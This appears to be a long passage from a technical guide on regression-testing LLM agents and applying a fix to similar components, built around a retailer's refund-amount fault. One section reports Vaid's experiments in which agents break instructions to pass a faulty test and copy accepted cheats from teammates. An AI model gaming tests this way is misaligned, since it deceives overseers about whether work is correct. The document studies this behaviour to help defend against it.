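Developers can take the kettle and mug refunds from ordinary traces and create the television case by editing the price in the kettle recording. A guard that only refuses refunds above the price would fail the television case.

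#### Where replay falls short

Chawla and Koul's agents used simulated models that always return the same output. Their replays matched the recordings in all 20 repetitions, but they haven't shown this for runs recorded from a commercial model. Their incidents have only three steps each, with no loops, retries or handovers between agents. Chronicle can't yet record tools that run in parallel or reproduce an exception from the recording. If developers forget to mark a call as a boundary, it runs live during replay without a warning.

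The tests take very little time, though. One pass over all six incidents took 3.6 milliseconds, and recording added 23 microseconds per crossing. The retailer can keep hundreds of replay tests and run them all after every code change.

A replay test can't show whether the new field description works. Chronicle returns 48213 as the result of the second model call whatever the template contains, because no model receives the template.

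### Repeated runs for behavior that varies

Suppose the retailer's old template leads the agent to follow the refund policy in 95% of test requests, and the developers want to know whether a new one has made it worse. A few failures prove little, since the old template also produces some. The developers have to compare two rates. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on a testing tool of the same name, gives a standard formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

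n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old pass rate and p₂ is the lower rate that the test should be able to detect. The chance of a false alarm is α, and the chance of missing a real drop of that size is β. The z values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power), they are 1.645 and 1.282. To distinguish 95% from 85%, the developers need

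n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.1² ≈ 150

runs of each version. The number rises steeply for smaller drops, because the difference is squared:

| Pass rate falls from 95% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51 |
| 85% | 150 |
| 90% | 470 |
| 94% | 8,900 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the developers ran the kettle request 150 times, they would learn only how the agent handles one broken kettle. They would do better to use 150 different requests, and to run the same ones on both versions. Bhardwaj also warns that some providers cache their answers to identical requests, so runs that look separate may be copies.

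Large suites need even more runs. With 50 groups of requests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% even if nothing has changed. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction that applies a stricter limit to the most suspicious result, here 0.1% instead of 5%. At that limit, distinguishing a 95% pass rate from an 85% pass rate takes about 335 runs per version for each group.

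Costs can therefore become prohibitive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5–15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000–75,000. A refund run with five short calls costs far less, but a company that tests a coding agent this way would have to choose carefully which comparisons to run.

#### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's tool has a separate "inconclusive" verdict for tests with too few runs to give a reliable answer. Developers set a minimum pass rate, and the tool calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

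For example, suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. Its pass rate is 90%, but the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 90 of 100, but with 180 of 200 the lower end of the interval is just above 85% and the version passes. Bhardwaj suggests sending inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release. This is sensible for a change in tone, but for an agent that pays out money, the retailer should probably run more tests first.

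Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions reports a failure only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop the developers care about. If that smallest drop is ten points and the true drop is exactly ten, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half the time. The test will therefore miss about half of these regressions, although Bhardwaj claims that it keeps its 90% power. With 150 runs per version, an observed drop of about six points is already significant. The developers should treat that as a failure or plan for more runs.

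#### Stopping early

Developers don't have to choose the number of runs in advance. If a new version fails its first five runs, there is little point in running another 145. But they can't apply an ordinary significance test after every run and stop once the result is significant, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, solves this problem. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the bad rate than the good one. With a good rate of 95% and a bad rate of 85%, the score changes as follows:

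- each pass adds ln(0.85 / 0.95) = −0.11
- each failure adds ln(0.15 / 0.05) = +1.10

The score starts at zero. For the same error rates as before, testing stops when it reaches one of two thresholds:

- at or below ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25, the version passes
- at or above ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89, the version fails

A version with no failures passes after 21 runs. Each failure cancels out about ten passing runs, so a version needs 32 runs to pass with one failure and 42 with two. A version fails if it has three failures in its first six runs or four in its first 17.

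The sequential test takes about 40 runs on average if the true rate is 95% and about 35 if it is 85%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 67, so stopping early saves 40–50%. Both tests treat the old version's 95% rate as known. The 150 runs per version aren't directly comparable, because they allow for uncertainty in that rate. The sequential test can take much longer if the true rate is between 85% and 95%, say 91%, so developers should set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if they reach it.

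#### AgentAssay's reported savings

Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction in runs. In experiments on short shopping, customer support and programming tasks, the sequential test needed 22 runs, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. But every run passed, so the test always stopped at the earliest possible point, and an agent that sometimes fails would need more runs.

The tool can also compare "fingerprints" of runs, which include the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behavior with a power of 86% (given as 79% elsewhere in the same report), while pass rates detected none because they stayed at 100% throughout. Bhardwaj hasn't yet published tests with deliberately introduced faults, so it isn't clear whether fingerprints detect harmful changes or just differences.

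The largest claimed saving is 100%, which the tool achieves by analyzing existing traces instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the report that this can't test a new version, which has no traces yet. Old traces can still be used to test a new rule, such as a stricter check on refunds, and the old version's results can serve as the baseline for several later comparisons.

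AgentAssay has a single author, who also built the tool. The sample-size formula and the sequential test are statistical methods well established independently of these experiments, but the savings depend on the experiments.

### Testing for a rare fault

If a fault occurs in 0.2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 1,500 runs. The retailer would therefore need about 1,500 ordinary requests to show that the test fails on the old template, about 1,500 more to show that it passes on the new one, and another 1,500 after every later change.

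Testing with the 40 recorded faulty runs takes much less compute. When the engineer re-ran their second model calls with the old description, the fault appeared 5.9% of the time, so 50 calls give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each re-run is a single model call rather than a complete run.

The team could send each of the 40 inputs three times, making 120 calls, and fail any version that produces two or more wrong amounts. The old description would fail this test more than 99% of the time. If the corrected description still produced a wrong amount in 0.1% of calls, the test would wrongly fail it less than 1% of the time. A rule that allowed no wrong amounts would wrongly fail it about 11% of the time, and developers would soon stop taking the test seriously.

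The recorded inputs contain the old template, so the test has to replace it with the current system prompt and tool descriptions each time it runs. Otherwise it would keep testing the September wording even after the developers changed it.

Recorded triggers cover only the fault that produced them. A new template could break other requests while these 40 still work, so the retailer also needs a broader set of ordinary requests.

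### Which tests to run after a change

Replay tests can run after every change to the code because they cost almost nothing. The choice is harder for live tests:

| Change | Live tests to run |
|---|---|
| Code of the payment tool or guard | None, unless the change affects text that the model reads, such as an error message |
| Harness | The full set if the change affects what the model receives |
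| Prompt or tool description | Recorded triggers for that component, then the broader set |
| Model or its settings, such as the amount of reasoning | The full set |
| No known change | A small fixed sample every day |

The daily sample is meant to catch changes that the operator didn't make. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes systems that pass their tests and later get worse because the provider updated the model or someone edited the documents the system searches. In healthcare and other regulated fields, a large enough change in behavior may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. Anthropic recommends running the suite on a schedule and after any change to the files that instruct its coding agent.

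When a provider announces an update in advance, the retailer can run the old and new models on the same requests before switching. It should compare the results for each type of request as well as overall, because a better average can hide a decline in some types. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied two model changes and two prompt changes in a coding agent, using a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. The study divided the tasks into groups of 5–19 on which the old version had behaved similarly.

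| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls instead of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Chance probably explains some of these declines. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure than before. They had built each group so that the old version succeeded on nearly all or nearly none of its tasks. A group with no failures can't improve, so random variation can only make it look worse. If such a group had ten tasks, each with a 5% chance of failing on a second attempt, it would get worse 40% of the time with no change to the agent. Running the old version twice would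 have shown how many groups decline by chance.

#### Testing the likeliest problems first

CASPER is a method for finding the groups that got worse without running every test. It works as follows:

1. Run all the tests on the old version and record the traces.
2. Measure each run's behavior, such as the share of steps spent on testing or how often the agent edits the same file.
3. Group tests with similar behavior and the same outcome.
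4. After a change, run one to four tests from each group on the new version.
5. Use the changes in outcome and behavior to predict which groups have got worse, and test those first.

Muse and colleagues scored each ordering by how early the declining groups appeared in it. With one test per group, CASPER scored 8–34% higher than a random order, and with four it scored 37–46% higher. Its largest advantage was 49%, with three tests per group.

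The comparison somewhat overstates CASPER's advantage. Before it starts ranking, CASPER runs four tests from each of 52 groups, a total of 208 runs, or 42% of the whole suite. The random order used none of those runs, although a team without CASPER could have used them for testing. Muse and colleagues also reported the best of 12 variants for each change. One of their measurements compares the files the agent edited with those in the known correct solution, which not every kind of task has. They haven't tried the method outside software repair.

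The retailer can use a much simpler version of the idea by sorting its test requests into types, such as damaged goods, partial refunds and late deliveries, and running 20 of each on the new version. If partial refunds fail more often than before, it should use the next few hundred runs to test those. If the suite has only 200 short requests, running all of them is easier.

### How test suites age

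Replay tests go out of date when the agent's sequence of calls changes. If the retailer adds a second order look-up, the September recording has no result for it. Chronicle reports an error when the number of calls to a recorded boundary changes, so developers know they need a new recording. It doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if the number of calls to each boundary stays the same.

A fresh run of the kettle request will almost certainly be correct, so to make the new recording, developers have to record a correct run and then replace the 3900 in the model's second reply with 48213. They should also check again that the test fails without the guard, since a test that uses an edited recording could easily pass whether or not the guard is there. They can only do this if they still have the unguarded code. Chawla and Koul store both versions of the tool with each recording.

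The correct answers can change too. If the retailer starts refunding the original delivery charge, a test that expects €39.00 will fail on an agent that correctly pays €43.90. Someone who knows the refund policy has to decide whether to change the test or the agent, so each test should have an owner. It should also link to its incident record, because a later developer may delete a test if nobody remembers why it exists.

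Recordings may also contain personal data, and a test can stay in use longer than the retailer is allowed to keep a customer's messages. Chronicle removes sensitive values before saving anything. For an old incident, developers can rewrite the complaint with an invented customer, as long as the order number and the faulty amount still match.

Live tests can also miss a gradual decline if developers compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose ten successive releases each lower the pass rate by one percentage point, from 95% to 85%. With 150 runs per version, each comparison has about a 10% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% when nothing has changed. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

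A test can also become less useful if developers use it too much. If they reword a prompt until all 40 recorded triggers pass, the result is weak evidence that the prompt will work on other requests. They can avoid this by setting aside some of the triggers and using them only for the final check before a release.

No accepted measure shows when a test suite is large enough. For conventional programs, developers can count the lines of code their tests run, but Huo and colleagues point out that this doesn't capture which tools an agent chooses or the order in which it uses them. Teams mostly rely on their own judgment, which leaves gaps. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7–8% of tests cover security, performance, privacy or similar requirements.

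### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code got worse for many users in March and April 2026 after three changes that had each gone through testing. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Complaints can't show how large the decline was, but Anthropic confirmed it and explained how its tests had missed it.

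The clearest case is the word limit that Anthropic added to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. Anthropic released the two together on 16 April. The limit had passed several weeks of testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, which also affected the previous model. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

A drop of this size is easy to miss even with the right evaluation. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it used. If the score was a pass rate that fell from 80% to 77%, a reliable comparison of two separate sets of runs would take about 3,200 runs per version. Using the same tasks for both versions could reduce that number considerably. The harm also came from the instruction combined with other prompt changes, so testing the instruction alone might not have revealed the problem.

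The reduced reasoning setting was a different kind of mistake, because the tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. The company tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic restored the higher level on 7 April. More test runs wouldn't have helped, since they couldn't have measured how much users valued quality over speed.

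The bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and automated tests rarely wait that long. A replay test could easily cover this case. Developers would record a session of several turns, move the test's clock forward by more than an hour after the second turn, and check that the harness deletes old reasoning once and keeps everything the model writes afterwards. The test needs no live model, because the error is in what the harness sends. It should fail on the version Anthropic released on 26 March and pass on the corrected version of 10 April.

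Anthropic tested one of its safeguards, an automated code reviewer, by giving it the old faulty change and the other code needed to understand that change. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is weaker evidence than a regression test, because the reviewer may miss the bug on another run.

The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. It also plans to have more of its staff use the public version, since internal experiments had hidden the reasoning bug. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will have a longer trial period and reach users gradually.

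Gradual release would also have limited the damage from the refund fault. If the retailer had used the new template for 5% of its refund runs, about 1,000 a week, it would have made about two overpayments in the first week instead of 40. The chance of at least one overpayment that week would have been 86%, and a daily comparison of payments with orders would have caught it.

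## Applying one fix to every similar component

The refund agent now has a guard and a corrected description of its payment field. But the retailer built its invoice and payout agents from the same template, and the incident record still lists both as open. Developers have until 25 September to find out whether the two agents have the same fault and whether the same fix would work for them.

### How often fixes miss copies

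Software engineers call duplicated pieces of code clones. When they fix a bug in one clone, it remains in any others they don't know about. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2017; the study dates from 2009) looked for such bugs in five systems: three C# systems and a Cobol one at two insurance companies, and an open-source Java program. Their tool searched for stretches of ten or more statements, or 20 in Cobol, that matched apart from a few edits. They then asked the systems' developers whether each difference between copies was deliberate and, if it wasn't, whether it was a fault.

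The tool found 1,427 groups of clones. The copies differed in 724 groups, the difference was unintended in 203 of those, and 107 of the 203 contained a fault. In one case, developers had added a check for a missing value to only one copy, so the other could still crash. Juergens and colleagues classified 17 of the 107 faults as able to crash a system or lose data. In the other 72% of the groups that differed, they counted the differences as deliberate, including any that nobody could explain. A script that made all the copies identical would therefore have removed many differences that developers wanted.

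*On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) found much less harm in three Java systems at a German engineering company. Only 10 of the 107 groups with differing copies (about 9%) had a documented fault. (The paper gives 17%, which matches 10 of the 58 faulty groups of all kinds.) When developers modified one of these clones, they changed its copies at the same time in 85% of cases. They fixed five of the ten faulty groups consistently. *An Empirical Analysis of Git Commit Logs for Potential Inconsistency* (2024) found that only about half of all changes to clones were simultaneous.

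The studies disagree partly because they counted faults differently. Wagner and colleagues used the company's issue tracker, which contains only faults somebody had noticed, while Juergens and colleagues had developers inspect code that might never have caused a complaint. The higher figure is probably the better guide to silent failures.

Wagner and colleagues also interviewed the three project leads. The developers who changed copies together least often (58%) didn't look for copies when they fixed bugs. The rates for the other two systems were 89% and 92%. One of those teams had a tool that flagged duplicates during programming, and the other discussed the consequences of each change beforehand. Three systems are too few to prove that these practices caused the difference, but keeping a list of known copies takes little effort.

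Developers often make the same fix more than once. Madeiral and Durieux (2021), in *A large-scale study on human-cloned changes for automated program repair*, examined 3,049 small bug fixes that each touched several places in the code. In 68% of them, developers had repeated the same or a similar change, and 48% of all the fixes consisted only of such repeated changes. The figures don't include places that needed the same change but that developers missed.

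Attackers look for similar components that a fix missed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2022), a security researcher at Google, counted 18 of them in the first half of 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of bugs that vendors had already patched. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days for the whole year. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) gives a share of 25% for 2020. These shares don't measure how often fixes are incomplete, because attackers choose variants on purpose and researchers count only detected attacks.

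Stone's cases show several ways a fix can fall short. In Windows and the Chromium browser, developers blocked the route the demonstration attack had taken, but attackers reached the same fault by another route. In an iOS component, the patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small, like a refund guard that only rejects amounts above the price. One bug on Google's Pixel phones had already appeared in a different part of Linux.

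### What agent components have in common

Agents can share a fault without sharing any code. The table lists the main connections to look for, with examples of faults the retailer could have.

| What the components share | A fault that could recur | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text copied from a template | "The order value" misleads the model in several agents | Every prompt and tool description |
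| A tool wrapper | The wrapper swaps two fields for every agent that calls it | The wrapper's callers |
| A tool schema (the names, types and descriptions of a tool's fields) | Separate tools each have an "amount" field with no unit | The schemas of all tools |
| The model | The model tends to pick up the wrong number from a long conversation | All agents on that model |
| Contact with other agents | One agent's wrong result becomes another's example | Shared notes, memories and messages |

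Research on conventional software suggests where to start. *CROSSFIX* (Tan, Li and Yan, 2021) studied 150 pairs of bug reports in which a developer had called a bug in one Java project similar to a bug in another. The most common link was a shared library, found in 76 pairs. The same error message linked 39 pairs, and the same functionality linked only five. Developers may notice shared libraries more easily, but it still makes sense for the retailer to begin with agents that use the same payment tool, even if their tasks have little in common.

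### Agents that copy each other

An agent's behavior can change with whatever it reads, including other agents' work. Code clones have no real equivalent to this, because a clone doesn't change when another clone goes wrong.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 17 experiments on programming tasks. In each task, one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

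In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The software automatically labeled code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to separate the effect of the example from the effect of its approval. When the cheat was labeled as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating can therefore spread even after a reviewer has caught it.

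Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The effect faded when agents could no longer see the example. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a different experiment, agents were given a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance.

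Warnings from honest agents helped most before the cheat had been approved. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one chat warning, and 2 cheated after a second. Once the cheat had been approved in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The experiments used a single kind of task with no honest way to pass, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so which models copy more may depend on the setup. The experiments also tested deliberate rule-breaking, whereas the refund fault is a mistake.

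Even so, the retailer should check what its agents read. If they consult a shared file of past cases, it may contain the 40 wrong refunds, each marked as a success. Developers should remove these examples rather than label them as errors, because an agent can't copy an example it never sees, and labels gave only partial protection in Vaid's experiments. Vaid hasn't tested whether removal stops the spread.

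### Searching for the same fault

The search starts with a list of components. Developers can collect every agent and tool name in the past three months of traces, then add every credential the payment provider has accepted. If a credential belongs to no listed agent, the list is incomplete. This method is safer than writing the list from memory, because developers are likely to forget the same agents that the fix missed.

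#### By text

Searching all prompts and tool descriptions for "the order value" takes seconds and finds exact copies, but it misses reworded ones. *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (Zhang, Tan and Zhang, 2026) examines how Soot, a Java analysis tool, was rebuilt as a separate project. Developers had renamed variables and changed how functions were called, so keyword searches often failed to find the matching code. Some of the old program's bugs had carried over to the new one.

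The developers had also postponed many safety checks. The new code referred to the old program in 22 places, 17 of which were to-do comments containing copied fragments of validation checks. A team that builds an agent from a template can easily do the same by copying the payment call first and leaving its safety check for later.

#### By code pattern

A pattern describes the structure of the faulty code instead of its wording. *Patch2QL* (Wang, Liu and Dong, 2024) derives such patterns from past fixes. It compares a function before and after a fix, then creates a rule that searches for code containing what the fix removed and lacking what it added. The rules found 71% of the known cases in a test on eight popular projects, and they also found seven new vulnerabilities.

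A rule based too closely on the fix can miss the fault. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The History Is the Detector* that developers sometimes place a check far from the dangerous operation, so a rule copied from the changed lines describes the repair rather than the problem. The retailer should search for the dangerous operation, here every call to a tool that moves money, and then see whether the code path leading to each call includes a check.

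A missing check is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a component is unsafe. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) explains that, for memory errors, the code that calls a function may already restrict the inputs enough to make it safe. Likewise, the payout tool might have no check of its own because the accounting system approves every amount beforehand.

#### By meaning

Wang, Liu and Dong's fourth and loosest level of similarity covers code that shares only its logic. This is often the level that matters for prompts, because "the order value", "order total or reference" and "value from the order" can all mislead a model though they share little text. A language model can compare such descriptions by meaning. It will probably do better if it is given one description at a time and asked a narrow question, such as "Could this field be mistaken for an identifier?", than if it is given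 all the prompts at once and asked to find problems.

#### By trace

Developers can also search for the failure's signature, the pattern it leaves in a trace. For the refund fault, the signature is a payment whose amount in cents equals the order number. Developers should extend the search to amounts that match any identifier in the run, because an invoice agent might use a customer number as the amount instead.

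Chance matches are rare enough to check by hand. If order numbers have five digits, a correct amount between €100 and €999.99 has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of matching one. Even if all 20,000 weekly refunds were in that range, there would be about one false match every five weeks. With ten five-digit identifiers in each run, there would be about two false matches a week.

A trace search finds only faults that have already happened and that the log recorded in enough detail. Developers have to test each similar component to find faults that could still happen.

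### The three agents, checked one by one

The incident left the retailer with two faults to search for: no code checked the amount, and the description of the field was misleading. The developers test the first by sending an absurd amount to a copy of each tool that can't move money. For the second, they adapt the 40 recorded refund inputs to each agent's task, keep the order data, and send each one to the model 50 times. The results might look like this:

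| Check | Refund agent | Invoice agent | Payout agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for "the order value" | Found and corrected | Found | Not found; a developer had changed it to "net amount due to the seller" |
| Code search for a check on the amount | Guard in place since 17 September | No check | No check |
| Trace search, week of the incident | 40 matches | No matches in 6,000 runs | Not possible; traces omit tool arguments |
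| Absurd amount sent to a copy of the tool | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Wrong amounts in 2,000 model calls | 0 | 9 | Not yet tested |
| **Amount unchecked?** | Fixed | Affected | Affected |
| **Description misleading?** | Fixed | Affected | Unknown |

The invoice agent would have looked safe if the developers had checked only the traces. Even if 6,000 runs show no faults, the true fault rate could still be 0.05%, or three wrong invoices a week.

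The payout agent's new wording looks clearer, but nobody has tested it, so the accurate entry is "unknown". That entry needs an owner, a deadline and an interim safeguard, such as a person's approval for every payout above €1,000. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues similarly separate "could not be tested" from "not exploitable" in their search for vulnerabilities.

An entry of "not affected" also needs a reason. The retailer's agent that answers customers' questions is marked "not affected" by the missing check because it has no tool with a lasting effect. If a developer later lets it issue vouchers, that reason no longer holds and the entry has to change.

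*Fix One, Miss Another* (2026) presents Reaper, a tool that takes the regression test for a past bug in a database system and rewrites it to reach related functions that developers hadn't fixed. Reaper found 61 bugs, and the systems' developers have confirmed 57 of them. A single old fix could expose bugs in several related functions. These results are good evidence for adapting old tests, although database tests produce clear results much more often than tests of a model's behavior.

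### One repair or several

The retailer can put one guard in front of all three tools, correct the common template, or edit each agent separately.

#### A shared guard

A shared guard protects every agent that goes through it, including those on the "unknown" list, and it works whatever the model writes. But the correct amount depends on the agent. Suppose the customer paid €39.00 for the kettle plus €4.90 for delivery, and the retailer keeps a 15% commission on the seller's price:

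| Agent | Correct amount | Effect of the rule "never more than the €39.00 price" |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, without delivery | €39.00 | Allows the correct refund |
| Invoice | €43.90 | Blocks the correct invoice |
| Payout | €33.15 | Allows the correct payout, but also an overpayment of up to €5.85 |

The rule is right for refunds, too strict for invoices and too loose for payouts. A better design shares one guard across the tools but has each tool register its own way to calculate the expected amount from the order. The guard compares this with the amount the agent proposes. If a tool hasn't registered a calculation, the guard blocks the action, so a new agent can't start paying out money unchecked.

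An error in the shared guard can also stop refunds, invoices and payouts at once. The guard protects only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can run commands and has the payment credential could call the payment service directly, so the retailer should give that credential only to the guarded tool.

#### The common template

Correcting the template prevents new agents from inheriting the fault, but existing agents get the fix only if they load the template each time they run. If developers copied the text into separate files, somebody has to update each one. Phones have the same problem on a larger scale. Beer (2022) describes phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and others that remained vulnerable because they had not received fixes for their graphics chip's software.

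Loading the template at run time solves this but spreads mistakes as quickly as fixes. The corrected refund description reads "refund amount in cents". If the invoice tool takes amounts in euros, a model that follows the new wording will write 4390 for the €43.90 invoice, and the customer will get a bill for €4,390. The common template should therefore contain only what is true of every agent, and each tool's schema should define its units.

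#### Separate edits

Separate edits can account for these differences, but developers have to remember every copy and can repair the wrong part of one. A checklist is enough to prevent these mistakes with three agents, but somebody will probably miss a copy if there are 300.

The retailer would do best to combine the approaches. It needs the shared guard first, because two agents can currently send any amount. It can then correct each description separately and move only the wording they share into the template.

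#### When the agents use different models

A change to a prompt can work on one model and do much less on another. Vaid made the same small edit to the shared record for three models, adding a note above the accepted cheat to say that the visible test was faulty. Each percentage comes from 84 agents:

| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
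| gpt-5.6-terra | 61% | 32% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |

The note reduced cheating in every case, but four out of five luna agents still cheated. Luna's cheating rate also started closest to 100%, and the change in its odds of cheating was similar to the others'. But the remaining failures are what matter to an operator. This was a single edit in an artificial task, so it shows that results can differ between models, but not how often they do. A prompt change can also affect different models similarly. The word limit that Anthropic added to its coding agent in spring 2026 lowered scores on both the new model and the previous one.

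If the retailer runs its invoice agent on a cheaper model, the 2,000 refund calls without a wrong amount aren't evidence for that agent, and developers have to repeat the calls on the cheaper model. They don't have to repeat them for the guard, because its code compares two numbers and gives the same result with any model.

### Releasing the fix in stages

A fix applied to every agent can introduce a new fault in all of them. A staged release limits the damage by sending a small part of the traffic to the new version first and increasing it as long as the results look good.

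A guard can start in observation mode, logging what it would have refused but letting everything through. After a week, the developers might find that the invoice guard would have refused 120 of 6,000 invoices, all with discount codes that its calculation ignored. They can correct the calculation before the guard affects any customer. Observation mode offers no protection, so the invoice agent also needs a crude temporary limit, such as requiring a person to approve any invoice above €1,000.

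The fewer cases a stage covers, the more common a problem must be to show up in it. Suppose the developers enforce the guard on 5% of invoices, or 300 a week. If it wrongly refuses 1% of valid invoices, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal within the week. If it wrongly refuses 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, and they would need about 3,000 invoices to reach 95%. A first stage with no wrong refusals therefore rules out only fairly common problems.

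Developers should assign each customer or order, rather than each run, to one version. Otherwise, a customer who tries twice may get different answers, and one version may have to continue work the other began. If the agents share notes, each version should have a separate set. Vaid's results suggest that the old version's behavior could otherwise spread to agents on the new one, and the comparison would no longer isolate the fix's effect.

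#### Going back

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The developers should decide beforehand what will trigger it, for example a single payment that doesn't match its order, or refusals above 1% of invoices. They also need a complete copy of the old version, including the prompt, tool descriptions, harness and model settings. A rollback that restores only some of these creates a combination nobody has tested. The provider may also have retired the old model.

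Rolling back a fix brings back the fault it repaired, so the retailer should release the guard and the new descriptions separately. If the invoice agent's new description turns out to confuse euros and cents, developers can then restore the old wording without removing the guard that blocks wrong amounts.

A rollback does not recover payments already made or remove notes that agents wrote to shared memory under the faulty version. Conversations that began before the rollback may also still contain the old instructions or examples. Developers should end these conversations and start new ones, and check the notes before other agents use them.

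### How much agents can help

Agents already do much of this search in security work. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM built a system called BugStone-E2E that starts from 19,325 published reports of serious vulnerabilities and 2,710 verified fixes, which it condenses into 1,033 search rules. It then works in order of cost:

1. A conventional program finds every place in the code that a rule might apply to.
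2. Simple filters remove the obviously harmless ones.
3. An agent examines each remaining place, with one rule and one question to answer.
4. Agents try to trigger the suspected fault in an isolated copy of the program.
5. An agent writes a patch. The attack must fail on the patched program and succeed again once the system removes the patch.

In 14 programs, the third step produced 2,933 findings, and the fourth obtained evidence from a running program for 644 of them, or 22%. Some of the other 78% may also be real, because the system couldn't test all of them. The 644 include crashes and memory errors that an attacker might be unable to exploit. Without the fourth step, developers would have had to sort through almost 3,000 findings by hand.

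Splitting the work this way also lets smaller, cheaper models do it, because deciding whether one call violates one rule takes less ability than exploring a whole program. Many agents can work in parallel. The retailer could likewise assign one agent to each tool description.

Agents can also transfer a fix from one program to another. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities*, built a system that repaired 51 of the 78 vulnerabilities in a test set of such cases. Before the system writes a patch, one of its agents compares the functions in the two programs and reports any differences. At the retailer, this step might reveal that one tool expects cents and another euros.

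Agents are less dependable at repair than at search. *PatchBench* (2026) examined patches that stopped the original attack but failed a more thorough check. Among 81 such patches from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 only blocked the symptom with incomplete local checks. The share was similar for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 (47 of 87) and for OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). A few patches were instead too strict and rejected valid inputs. Raising the budget to as much as $25 didn't solve the problem. *SecProbe* (2026) describes agents that secured one operation but left another path to the same fault open. Vendors' own patches failed in the same way in several of Stone's cases.

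Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but any model's repair should have to pass tests that the model hasn't seen. These tests should cover other ways to trigger the fault, as well as valid inputs that must still work. Tests for the invoice guard could include an order with a discount code, one with a partial delivery, and one in which the wrong amount is lower than the right one.

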